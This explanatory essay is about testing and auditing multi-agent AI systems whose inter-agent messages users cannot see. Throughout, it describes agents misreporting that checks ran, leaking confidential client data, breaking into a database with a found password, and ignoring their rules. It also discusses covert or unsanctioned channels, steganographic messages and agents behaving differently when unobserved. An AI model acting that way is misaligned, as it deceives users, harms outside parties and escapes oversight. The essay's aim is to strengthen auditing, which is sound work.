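# Testing multi-agent AI systems whose internal messages the user cannot see

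## How several agents work behind one interface, and who can see what

A multi-agent AI system is two or more agents that use one another's outputs. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a web search or a calculator, and acts over many steps before it stops. These definitions are close to those in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains how its Research feature answers a question.

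Many products place such a system behind a single chat box. The user types one request, gets one answer, and may see no sign that more than one agent took part. Usually one agent, called the orchestrator, splits the task, instructs the others and writes the final answer. The agents that carry out the parts are called worker agents, or often subagents in product documents. Some systems, called swarms, have many agents, often hundreds, and little or no central direction.

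Testing each agent on its own does not show how the group will behave. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, starts from the premise that agents that are each safe and reliable can still form a system that is neither, because errors can grow as they pass from agent to agent, and agents can convince one another of something false. A tester would therefore want to see what the agents send one another, which a chat interface usually doesn't show.

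### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a consultant advises a water company that wants to replace its pumps and has not yet made this public. She opens an assistant that her firm subscribes to, attaches a quote from a pump maker, and asks for a two-page report on whether the maker would be a sound supplier and what its offer would cost in dollars. The quote is in euros and has the client's name at the top. An orchestrator and three workers run behind the chat box. One worker searches, one calculates and one checks.

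The orchestrator starts with a plan: look into the supplier's finances and delivery record, work out the cost, check every figure, and write up the results. In Anthropic's Research feature, the lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside its own conversation so that the plan isn't lost if the conversation gets too long. In the 2025 version, the model can hold 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and the system cuts off anything beyond that.

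Anthropic's engineers found that each worker needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. When the orchestrator gave only a short instruction, workers misread the job or ran the same searches as other workers. A person or an agent must also decide how much of the orchestrator's own conversation each worker receives. OpenAI's developer interface lets one agent create others and leaves that decision to the agent that creates them. In the supplier case, the orchestrator copies its entire conversation to the search worker, including the attached quote.

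The search worker then sends queries to outside sites, reads the results and saves notes in a folder that all the agents can open. The calculation worker takes the price from the quote, looks up an exchange rate, multiplies, and saves the result in the same folder. The checking worker should start once both files exist and compare each figure with its source.

Each worker sends back a short summary. If the orchestrator finds a gap, it can send a worker out again or create a new one. Otherwise, it writes the report. The consultant reads that the supplier has made a profit in each of the last five years and that the offer comes to $242,000. A line at the bottom reads "All figures checked against sources."

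Real systems vary considerably from this pattern. Workers in OpenAI's interface can create workers of their own, with no fixed limit on depth. In the "agent teams" that Anthropic offers in its coding tool, the members share a task list and write to one another directly. In Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, each agent keeps a separate conversation, but all of them work on the same set of files. An internal channel is any path by which agents pass information to one another, including messages and the shared folder in the supplier case. The consultant has two pages of the run's trace, which is the full record of every agent's instructions, messages, tool calls, memory writes and outputs.

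### Three failures that leave the report intact

Suppose those two pages are accurate from beginning to end. Several things may still have gone wrong.

The checker may never have run. The orchestrator could have created it and then, after the checker stalled waiting for a file, eventually written the report anyway. It would have included the closing line because the plan called for a check. Even a log of the orchestrator's actions could mislead. OpenAI warns developers that an action to create or wait for a worker can show as completed before the worker has finished its task.

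Another possible failure is that the search worker revealed the client's identity. Its instructions included the whole quote, so it put the names of the water company and the pump maker into one query and sent it to an outside site, which now has a record that the company is considering this supplier. The query is a side effect, meaning a change the run makes outside the answer, as a sent email or an edited file would be.

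The third possibility is that two mistakes cancel out by luck. The pumps cost €200,000 and freight adds €20,000, so the correct total at 1.10 dollars to the euro is $242,000. The calculation worker forgot the freight and used an old rate of 1.21, but €200,000 at 1.21 is also $242,000. On the next quote, for €300,000 plus €60,000 of freight, the same two mistakes would give $363,000, which is $33,000 too low.

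All three are hidden failures, in which something fails inside the run but the final answer still looks acceptable. An output-only test, which judges a run only by its final answer, would pass the report each time. A trace-level test, which also judges the recorded steps, might catch them. It is also the natural basis for failure attribution, which is working out which agent caused a run to fail and at which step.

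But some of these problems are easier to catch from the outside than others. More quotes would soon expose the bad arithmetic. The missing checker would become noticeable only when another worker made a mistake that the checker should have caught. The leaked name might never appear in any answer, however many reports the consultant orders.

### Who can see what

Four parties have some view of a run. The user is the consultant. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system, here the software firm that sells the assistant, and it may hold some or all of the logs. The provider is the company that runs the underlying models. One company can be both operator and provider, as Anthropic is for its Research feature. An outside auditor might work for the consultant's firm or for a regulator, and depends on what the others hand over. An auditor with only an ordinary account is in the same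 position as the consultant. Both are then user-facing observers, people who see only what the product's interface returns.

The table shows who can usually see what, though some products differ. Usage totals are counts of tokens and tool calls, and the resulting charges. Private reasoning is the text a model generates for its own use before it acts or answers.

| Observation point | User | Operator | Provider | Outside auditor |
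|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a log | Yes, for as long as it keeps the text | Yes, with an ordinary account |
| Side effects | Only in the user's own files and accounts | Those that pass through tools it runs | Those that pass through tools it hosts | Those in logs it receives or on test sites it sets up |
| Usage totals | Sometimes, as a bill or a counter | Yes | Yes | From the user's bill or the operator's |
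| Tool calls | A selection, if the interface lists any | Often all, sometimes only the orchestrator's | Those its servers run, and the requests for the rest | If the operator shares its log |
| Inter-agent messages | Rarely | Readable, encrypted or absent, depending on the product | In principle, if it keeps them | Only through the operator or provider |
| Shared memory | Only files that the product delivers | Yes, where it hosts the storage | Yes, where it hosts the storage | Through whoever hosts the storage |
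| Private reasoning | In part, if at all | Readable, summarised, encrypted or absent | In principle, if it keeps it | Only through the operator or provider |

How much the operator can see is the least settled. According to the Department of Industry report, an organisation that deploys every agent in a system can inspect and monitor each of them as it sees fit. This is true when the operator's own software carries the messages between agents, because the text passes through that software. If the provider's servers carry the messages, the claim is wrong, or at least overstated, because the operator gets only what the provider chooses to return.

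Usage totals can include activity that an observer cannot otherwise see. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a research feature of the Grok models, the feature returns only the leading agent's tool calls and answer by default, but the bill counts the tokens and tool calls of every agent. The consultant could not tell from these totals what the search worker typed.

The provider's entry in the table is "in principle" because its machines must process the text for the models to work. The provider does not necessarily keep the text or allow its staff to read it. Anthropic wrote that, to protect users' privacy, it monitors how the agents in its Research feature make decisions and interact, but not the contents of individual conversations. This kind of monitoring might well reveal that a checker never reported back, but it is unlikely to reveal a client's name in a query.

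Even an auditor who gets the operator's log may not have the full trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing logs often omit or only weakly represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. It says an auditable system must produce trustworthy evidence of what it did, preserve that evidence, and expose it to the people who need it. The supplier assistant could fail any of these requirements by never recording the instruction that carried the client's name, deleting it after a day, or storing it where no auditor can reach it. Some of the evidence is also outside the system, on the server of the site that received the query. A test report therefore needs a scope statement listing the system, observation points and failures that the test covered.

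### Four ways a message can stay out of sight

Messages between agents can be hidden in at least four ways. Each has a different cause, and a tester has to ask for something different in each case.

Often the message is stored in a log in plain text, but the interface does not display it. In Anthropic's multi-agent sessions, the main event stream gives a condensed view, with the start and end of each worker's job, and a developer can open an agent's own thread to see its reasoning and tool calls. The consultant could do the same only if the software firm had built that option into her interface.

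The motive in such cases is mostly to avoid clutter. xAI's stated aim is a response that is "clean and focused". OpenAI's *Subagents*, on the coding tool Codex, adds that test logs and exploration notes bury useful information in the main conversation, and that the model's performance drops as the conversation fills up. Workers therefore return summaries instead of raw output, and the orchestrator works from those summaries. If the search worker's summary leaves out the query that named the client, the orchestrator cannot include that query in its report, even when instructed to disclose everything, unless it goes back and looks for it.

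A provider can go further and encrypt or withhold the messages, so that the operator has only an unreadable string or nothing. OpenAI's developer interface does this, and so has Codex with some models since June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. In the developer interface, the names of sender and recipient stay legible, so the software firm could notice that its checking worker never sent the orchestrator anything. But it could not tell from the encrypted instructions whether the search worker had received the client's name, and an auditor would have to ask the provider.

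The Decoder reports that OpenAI has not explained the change in Codex and offers two guesses. OpenAI may want to stop rivals from training their own models on the messages, or it may want to pass work between agents without storing readable text on its servers. Both are plausible, but neither is confirmed. Similar motives are easier to document for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers work together without revealing their internal memory or proprietary logic. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a way to protect private data and intellectual property.

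An unsanctioned channel has no designer's motive behind it, because the people who run the system did not intend it and may not know it exists. If the search and calculation workers could not message each other, for example, the search worker might start leaving requests in the names of files in the shared folder. One file name might contain an exchange rate from an old web page, which the calculation worker would pick up, and that would be how 1.21 got into the sum. The storage log would list every file name, but nobody at the software firm would think of file names as messages. Agents have set up their own channels in at least one real incident. A tester who could read all the official messages would still miss this channel, and would have to watch every place where one agent can write and another can read.

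In the last condition, the channel may be official and the log complete, but people cannot read the record. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and researchers have built systems in which one agent sends such numbers to another without first putting them into words. An operator could save every number and still not know whether the message included the client's name. *Beyond tokens* (2026) sorts the methods by what the sender passes on: the numbers that stand for the words themselves, the intermediate results that the model computes for each word (its hidden states), or the larger store of results that the model looks back to as it generates the next word (the KV cache). These methods are attractive because text takes time to generate and, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out, may leave out useful details.

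Latent-space communication between agents seems confined to research for now. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) states that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language. An outsider cannot verify this for a product whose messages arrive encrypted, but the standing instructions OpenAI publishes for its agents describe message contents as text.

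Text messages can also be steganographic, hiding one meaning inside another that looks innocent. The Department of Industry report raises this possibility for agents that belong to different organisations. A sentence about delivery times might carry a price signal, and an auditor who read the full log would see only the delivery times. One of the report's controls is a test in which the agents are led to believe that nobody is monitoring them, while the tester watches for a change in behaviour. A change would show that the agents act differently when they believe they are unobserved, which the report treats as a precondition for covert messages, but the tester still would not know what any of the messages meant.

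## Theory: what inputs and outputs can and cannot establish

The consultant has her two-page report and wants to know whether anything went wrong while the agents produced it. Whether she can find out depends on how many different runs could have produced the same report.

An observer of a run sees o = g(t), where t is the run's trace and g is a function that discards most of it, so many traces can give the same o. The observer can tell from o whether the run had some property only if all the traces that give that o have the property or none do. For example, if the checker ran in some of those traces and not in others, the observer can't tell whether it ran, and a closer reading of o won't help. Asking the assistant may not help either, because the orchestrator could write "yes" whether or not the checker ran.

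Security researchers use nearly the same definition for the opposite purpose. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, describes opacity as the requirement that an outside observer can never be certain whether a system is, was or will be in a secret state. *Opacity with Orwellian Observers and Intransitive Non-interference* (2013) groups all the runs that look alike into an "observation class" and counts a secret as disclosed only if every run in the class has it. An engineer guarding a secret therefore wants each class to include runs with and without it, while a tester wants all the runs in a class to agree.

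A property may be decidable from one answer but not from another. A wrong total proves that something went wrong in the run, but a correct total doesn't prove that nothing did, because the agents may have made mistakes that cancelled out. Outside knowledge can also rule out some traces. If the operator's software releases a report only after the checker has returned a result, every possible trace includes the checker, so the consultant can infer from the report's existence that the checker ran. She would have to trust the operator's description of the software or rely on someone who had examined it.

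### Which evidence settles which question

The table sorts some questions about the supplier report by the least evidence that settles them.

| Question | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is $242,000 the right total? | The answer | Anyone with the quote and the exchange rate can redo the sum |
| Has the supplier made a profit in each of the last five years? | The answer | Anyone can compare the claim with the supplier's accounts, if they are public |
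| Did the client's name reach an outside site? | Side effects | The site's log contains the query |
| Did a worker alter a file in the consultant's account? | Side effects | She can compare the file with an earlier copy |
| Did the checker run before the orchestrator wrote the report? | The trace | The closing line reads the same either way |
| Did the calculation include freight and use the current rate? | The trace | Two mistakes can give the same total as none |
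| Did the search worker receive the whole quote? | The trace | Receiving it leaves no mark outside the run |

Side effects are worth checking separately, even when the answer describes them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by telling the user it has booked a flight. Success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

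Finding the client's name in one site's log proves the leak, but if the name isn't there, the search worker may still have sent it to another site. To rule out a leak, a tester needs a record of everything that left the system.

### What repetition adds

Repeating the test helps only when a new input changes how the hidden failure affects the answer. More quotes would therefore expose the bad arithmetic but might never expose the leaked name.

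Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), a study of defects in Java programs, uses a model in which a test exposes a fault only if the program reaches the faulty code, its internal state becomes wrong there, and the wrong state carries through to the output. If only the last condition fails, the program passes the test despite the internal error. In the study, such passes were more common in high-level tests than in low-level ones. Testing agents through a chat box is about as high-level as testing can be, so the problem may well be worse for them, though Java programs are only an analogy.

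Suppose a particular internal failure occurs in a share p of a multi-agent system's runs, and a share q of those failures reach the answer in a form the tester notices. A tester who sees only answers will see the failure in a share pq of runs. From these tests, the tester can estimate pq but not p or q separately.

Suppose a tester orders 300 reports and finds nothing wrong. The chance of 300 clean reports is (1 − pq)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when pq is just under 1%. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that pq is below about 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three: if none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who review drug studies, warns that such a result doesn't show that the drug is harmless, and that readers must ask how thorough the detection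 methods were, which q measures in the agent case.

To get an upper limit on p, the rate of internal failures, the tester has to divide the limit on the visible failure rate by q, the share of internal failures that surface. If one in five surfaces, p may still be near 5%. At that rate, the 300 runs would contain about 15 internal failures, of which three would surface on average, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in twenty. If only one in a hundred surfaces, the limit on p is about 99%. If q is unknown, it could be zero, so p has no useful upper limit.

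More tests help if q is known and not too small. Lowering the upper bound on p to 1% takes about 1,500 clean reports if one internal failure in five surfaces, and about 30,000 if one in a hundred does. Visible failures set a lower bound on p even when q is unknown, because q cannot exceed 1 and so p is at least pq. Six visible failures in 300 runs, for example, suggest that internal failures occur in about 2% of runs or more. Output tests can therefore show that a system fails often, but they can show that it rarely fails only if q is known.

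An assistant also has no single q, because each kind of failure has its own. Suppose the checker fails to run in 10% of runs, and in 2% of those runs another worker makes a visible mistake that the checker would have caught. Only 0.2% of all reports would be wrong for this reason. A tester who ordered 300 reports would have a better than even chance of seeing no error, even though about 30 of them would have gone out unchecked. To measure q, researchers need both the answer and the trace from the same runs, which some experiments now have.

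All these figures assume that the test quotes resemble the consultant's real work. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives a limit on how well testing can estimate risk when they don't. It considers a model that misbehaves only under a hidden condition, which has probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in use. Suppose the condition changes the average loss, measured from 0 to 1, by L. If a tester draws m inputs at random, no method of estimating the risk in use can guarantee an expected error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

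If the supplier assistant gets the total wrong only on quotes longer than 50 pages, and these make up one in 1,000 test cases but 30% of the consultant's work, the bound after 150 tests is about 6 percentage points. A tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one long quote. This is a worst case, because a tester who suspects that length matters can test long quotes. But a tester with no idea what the condition is may gain little by choosing inputs cleverly. In Srivastava's version for chosen queries, each query still meets the condition with probability ε. These results also concern failures that show in the answer once the condition holds, and a leaked name may not show even then.

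### The argument over black-box audits

A consultant who can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs, but nothing in between, has what auditors call black-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations of AI models still work this way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access. A query can show that a failure exists by triggering it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule one out.

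Casper and colleagues raise several other objections to black-box audits. A black-box auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately, and so cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of a filter on its output. The auditor's choice of inputs biases the results, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw. The system's own explanations don't make up for the missing access, because language models tend not to describe their reasoning faithfully. Casper and colleagues also think a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators or the public to trust a system without good reason.

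They propose white-box access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal computations, along with "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. They were writing about AI models, so the remedy needs some changes for the supplier assistant. An auditor could learn from the trace whether the checker ran on the consultant's request, without seeing the weights, which would not show this. Their points about finite queries and inseparable parts also apply to the assistant, and a system of four agents has more parts to separate.

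In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. It doesn't directly expose the company's code or data, it costs less than the alternatives, and the same test can work on different systems and after the developer changes the model. They also point out that an auditor can attribute an output to the system under test, whereas systems with the same design can behave very differently. This matters when auditing agents, because a diagram that includes a checker doesn't show that the checker runs. But Srivastava's hidden condition is a counterexample to their claim that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

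The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot establish some things, such as whether developers follow good practice, and that auditors often need further evidence. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and asks what evidence would overturn it. Suppose the presumption is that the assistant skips its check in more than 1% of runs. While q is unknown, no number of clean answers can overturn this presumption, but a large enough sample of traces can. Their own method therefore requires more than black-box access for this question.

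One complete trace can provide as much evidence as several answers, which also weakens the argument from cost. Sixty complete traces without a failure put an upper limit of about 5% on p, without the auditor having to know q. If one failure in five surfaces, it takes 300 clean answers to establish the same limit. The auditor must, however, read the traces well enough to catch any failures they contain.

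Confidentiality and security are harder to dismiss. The trace of the supplier report contains the client's name, the quote and the operator's instructions to its agents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

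Casper and colleagues answer that other industries have dealt with this problem. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. They think these measures could make the risk of a leak comparable to the risk from the company's own employees.

Supervised access of this kind has become a practical compromise. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred but currently unfeasible format. By October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions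 but could not veto METR's findings. Customer data remained off limits, and the trace of a customer's request would presumably count as customer data. Even with this access, an auditor might be unable to tell the consultant what had happened in her run unless she agreed to release the trace.

Special hardware may offer a way around that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took under two hours. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which reports a later evaluation of this kind,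 legal agreements and code review have replaced computing power as the main bottleneck.

An operator could in principle do the same with traces. An approved program would count the runs in which the checker reported back before the orchestrator wrote its answer, and the auditor would receive the count without seeing any client's name. The certificate would prove which program had run, but the auditor would still need assurance that the operator had supplied complete traces.

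### Does a failure matter if it never reaches the answer?

An operator might reply that if the report is right, the consultant has what she paid for, and mistakes made along the way are no more her concern than a colleague's crossed-out drafts. This argument has considerable merit. When one agent corrects another's mistake, the system is working as designed. Tests that require a fixed procedure can also penalise a better solution. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better.

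A failure can harm someone without changing the system's answer. The leaked name is the clearest example, because the harm begins when the query reaches the outside site. If the pump maker learns that the water company is looking into it, it may hold out for a higher price. Even if the pump maker never finds out, the consultant's firm has broken a confidence.

Other failures harm people who have nothing to do with the request. Suppose the search worker obtained the supplier's delivery record by logging in to a trade database with a password it had found in a public file. The break-in harms the database's owner but improves the consultant's report, so a test that scored only the answer would reward the system for it.

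A correct output can also be the result of luck. The two mistakes in the supplier report cancelled out, but they would not on the next quote, and a consultant who plans to use the assistant again needs a method that works. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* similarly argues that hidden software defects inflate estimates of reliability and may surface after an unrelated change to the code. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of recorded agent runs, found a milder case in runs that had received full marks. In 11 instances, an agent did a sum in its own text when its rules required a calculator tool. The paper's example, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct, but the agent's procedure did not ensure that it would be.

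A check that didn't run may do no harm if the other workers make no mistakes. But the consultant reads in the report's closing line that the agents checked every figure, so she may decide not to check them herself. She would then have neither the agents' check nor her own, and wouldn't know that the agents' check never ran. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state through a violation, and reports that they make up about 27% of GPT-5's successes. Some of these violations would be visible to a user, since the criteria include whether the agent answered the user's questions.

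The objection does hold for many breaches of procedure. In 128 of 140 traces from Claude models, *Willful Disobedience* found agents writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which their rules forbade. This need not affect the user or anyone else. The same is true of a repeated search that costs a few cents or a wrong sum that the checker corrected. A hidden failure is harmless if it disclosed nothing, harmed nobody outside the run, left the system with a method that would also work on the next task, and did not lead the system to report a check that never happened.

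A tester who sees only answers usually can't tell whether a failure meets those conditions. An auditor who has read the trace can use the objection to set some failures aside, but the objection doesn't justify doing without the trace. The exception is a task where only the answer matters. If the consultant asks for ten talk titles, shares nothing confidential and uses an assistant that has no web search or other tools, she can judge the result by reading the titles.

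## What product documents disclose and what the rules require

When the answer alone isn't enough, the consultant or her software supplier can check the product documentation to see what else the system returns. The documentation is quick to read and fairly reliable on this point, because programmers build on it and complain when it is wrong. But it describes the system's design rather than any particular run, and it goes out of date quickly, since some of the features below are still in beta.

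### What xAI's multi-agent model returns

According to documentation that xAI updated on 24 November 2026, its multi-agent model puts either 4 or 16 agents on a request, including a leader that acts as the orchestrator. The operator chooses the number. Software that calls the model through OpenAI's programming library sets it through the "reasoning effort" level, where low and medium give 4 agents and the two higher levels give 16. An operator who raised the effort from medium to high to get more careful thought would quadruple the number of agents.

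xAI returns the leader's tool calls and answer and encrypts the workers' reasoning, tool calls and outputs. By default, the response leaves out even the encrypted version. An operator can request it with a setting called `use_encrypted_content`, so that the agents keep their context when the user asks a follow-up question. The operator then stores a record of the workers' activity that it can't read. If the search worker had sent the water company's name to an outside site, the evidence might be on the software firm's own disks, but no search for the name would find it.

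Operators also cannot give this model tools that run in their own software. xAI's servers run the built-in tools, such as web search, so a worker's query does not pass through the operator. According to the documentation, operators can connect remote tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An operator that ran its own search service this way, with xAI's search switched off, should receive every worker's query in readable form, because its server could not run the search otherwise.

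The response also includes two usage fields, one for tokens and one for calls to tools on xAI's servers. Like the bill, these totals include the workers' activity. If the response shows five searches by the leader and the total in the usage field is 45, the operator can infer that the workers ran 40, but not which worker ran them or whether the leader used the results.

The totals also wouldn't show whether the checker did its job. A checker that compared every figure with its source could use about as many tokens as one that opened the same files and approved them without comparing anything. An unusually low total might make the operator suspicious, but the supplier might just have been easy to research. The totals are also xAI's own count, and verifying them from outside is a separate problem. The consultant, who pays the software firm for a subscription, may never see the totals.

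### What OpenAI's developer interface leaves readable

OpenAI's developer interface has a multi-agent feature that encrypts the messages between agents. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's guide, the feature was available only with the GPT-5.6 models. By November, OpenAI had extended it to newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

The operator can still read a good deal of the record besthe messages themselves. When the orchestrator creates a worker, the record shows the worker's name and a setting, `fork_turns`, that controls how much of the orchestrator's conversation the worker receives. In the guide's example, the instruction is encrypted, but `fork_turns` is readable and set to "all". If the software firm found that value in the record for the search worker, it could infer that the worker had received the whole quote, including the client's name. With a more restrictive value, the firm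 couldn't tell whether the worker had received the name, because the orchestrator might have put it in the encrypted instruction.

The operator can see even more if its own software runs the tools. Any agent can call a function that the operator has defined, and the request arrives with the agent's name attached. If the software firm supplied the search function, it would see the leaked query before it left the system and could block it. The guide's sample programs also print each worker's name and text as the text arrives, in a separate stream from the answer for the user.

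Another sample program keeps only the text that the orchestrator has marked as its final answer and discards the rest of what comes back. A software firm that copied this code would give the consultant a clean report, but it would hide more from her than OpenAI does, because it would discard information that OpenAI had sent in readable form. She would do well to ask the operator what it receives and discards before asking OpenAI to decrypt anything.

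Turning on OpenAI's multi-agent feature also removes summaries of the model's private reasoning and the option to limit the number of tool calls. OpenAI automatically compresses each agent's conversation when it gets long. The operator can limit how many workers are active at once (the default is three), but there is no fixed limit on the total number a run creates.

### How Codex instructions became unreadable

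Codex runs on the developer's machine and sends requests to OpenAI's models. It used to save the orchestrator's instructions to workers in plain text on that machine. The blogger Vaughan (2026) traces the switch to encryption in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*. OpenAI merged the encryption code on 5 June 2026 and released it three days later in version 0.138.0. The code applied to a new system for coordinating agents, MultiAgentV2. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made that system the default for Sol and Terra, the larger GPT-5.6 models.

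The Decoder reports that encryption was also mandatory for developers using GPT-5.5 for a while, until OpenAI apparently reversed the change. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, still used readable instructions.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News explained that the models work on decrypted text, correcting others who first thought the models were now computing directly on encrypted text. The orchestrator's model runs on OpenAI's servers and writes an instruction there. The servers encrypt the instruction and send the ciphertext to Codex on the developer's machine. Codex starts a worker and sends the ciphertext back to the servers, which decrypt it so that the worker's model can read it. The developer's machine never holds the key or a readable copy of the instruction.

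The encryption covers the text the orchestrator sends when it creates a worker, messages an existing worker, or assigns a follow-up task. In each case, the history still shows that the orchestrator delegated something, but the field that used to contain the text is empty. According to the Hacker News thread, the workers' own activity stayed readable, including their output and the commands they ran. In June, OpenAI also documented the `/agent` command for switching between agents.

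One commenter imagined an investigator reading such a log after a disaster. The log contains an encrypted instruction, then a summary of the worker's reasoning that it needs to drop the production database, then the command that deletes it. The investigator knows which agent did the damage and when, but not whether the orchestrator told it to.

Vaughan lists failure attribution first among the things developers lost, since they can no longer tell whether an instruction was bad or the worker misunderstood a good one. Security staff can't check whether the orchestrator passed a password to a worker. Developers who revise the standing instructions for Codex can't see how this changes the way the orchestrator divides the work. A commenter on Hacker News added that a user might pay for 20 workers without knowing whether they were useful or all doing the same job.

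According to The Decoder, several developers say the handoff to a worker fails because the system can't decrypt the instruction, in some cases even when both agents use the same model. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées*, an article on a French site for programmers, reports that some developers stopped using workers or turned to open-source tools.

Most of the other complaints concern what might go wrong rather than a particular failure that somebody missed.

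### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the record. Remizov traced the loss to the encryption code of 5 June in *Regression*, a bug report posted on the code-sharing site GitHub under the username ignatremizov. Remizov proposed keeping the encrypted delivery unchanged and adding a plain-text copy of each instruction to the developer's local history. Remizov also published a modified version of Codex that does this. It lets users choose encrypted messages, plain text, or encrypted messages with a readable copy of up to 8 KiB (roughly 8,000 characters of English).

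A tester would want to know where the copy comes from. Codex has no key, so it can't decrypt the instruction to make the copy. The modified version adds a readable field to the form that the orchestrator fills in when it delegates a task, which suggests that the orchestrator writes the task twice. If so, the two texts might not match. A copy that OpenAI's servers made from the instruction would be better evidence, though the developer would then have to trust OpenAI.

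Even an exact copy of the instruction could leave out information the worker received. In the supplier case, the instruction might be "research the company in the attached quote", while the client's name reached the worker through the copied conversation. The tester would also need a record of that conversation.

According to Vaughan, an OpenAI contributor declined the request because the protocol was still under development. The bug report remained unresolved on 27 July, when Vaughan was recommending Luna to developers who needed a readable record. Some of the other suggested workarounds may not work. One is to switch off MultiAgentV2 in the settings, but the day before suggesting this, Vaughan wrote that Sol and Terra ignore that setting. Another is to require approval before Codex creates a worker and to read the instruction in the approval prompt, but the prompt can't display the instruction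 if the servers encrypt it before it reaches the developer's machine, as the Hacker News thread describes.

Developers can still restrict what workers do without reading the instructions workers receive. In a post on how it runs Codex safely, OpenAI describes requirements that administrators set and users cannot override, along with rules for particular commands. One rule lets agents inspect the state of a server cluster and read its logs. Such rules could stop a worker from deleting a database whether or not the orchestrator had ordered it, but they wouldn't reveal the orchestrator's instructions.

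### Why OpenAI might encrypt the instructions

The two explanations that The Decoder offers, protection against copying and privacy, remain guesses.

In support of the first, The Decoder mentions suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5.2 model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Commenters on Hacker News think that Sol and Terra were specially trained to decide when to create a worker and what to tell it, and that OpenAI wants to protect this skill. Others suspect that OpenAI is targeting unofficial resellers, who pass customers' requests through their own servers and can collect the responses. But one commenter found it odd to hide these instructions when the rest of Codex is open source.

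The privacy explanation fits OpenAI's developer interface, which already encrypts other intermediate data that customers send back with later requests. Privacy would explain why OpenAI encrypts the text in transit, but not why a developer can't keep a readable copy on a private machine. Protection against copying would explain that restriction, since the developer is one of the people who might copy the text. Vaughan's more mundane suggestion, that OpenAI wants to finish the protocol before it commits to an audit feature, would also explain it.

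Security is another ordinary reason to encrypt messages between agents. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends encryption because messages can sit in queues where the safeguards on the network connection no longer protect them. A signature also lets the receiving agent check who sent an instruction and whether anyone has altered it. AWS recommends separate keys for each "trust zone". An operator that held the keys for its own zone could decrypt its agents' messages for an auditor, whereas in Codex only OpenAI holds the key.

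### Products that show more

Anthropic's multi-agent sessions are more open because a developer can read a worker's thread, but Anthropic hides some information in other products. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that Claude Code, its coding tool, stores the model's private reasoning on the developer's machine in encrypted form.

Codex with Luna is also a useful comparison because a developer can change the model and keep the rest of the tool. The table shows what the developer or operator gets from the OpenAI and xAI products.

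| Product | Instructions to workers | Workers' tool calls | Workers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's multi-agent model | Absent, or ciphertext on request | Absent, or ciphertext on request | Absent, or ciphertext on request |
| OpenAI's developer interface | Ciphertext, with readable names and settings | Readable for functions the operator runs | Text readable as it arrives, messages to the orchestrator encrypted |
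| Codex with Sol or Terra | Ciphertext | Readable | Readable |
| Codex with Luna | Readable | Readable | Readable |

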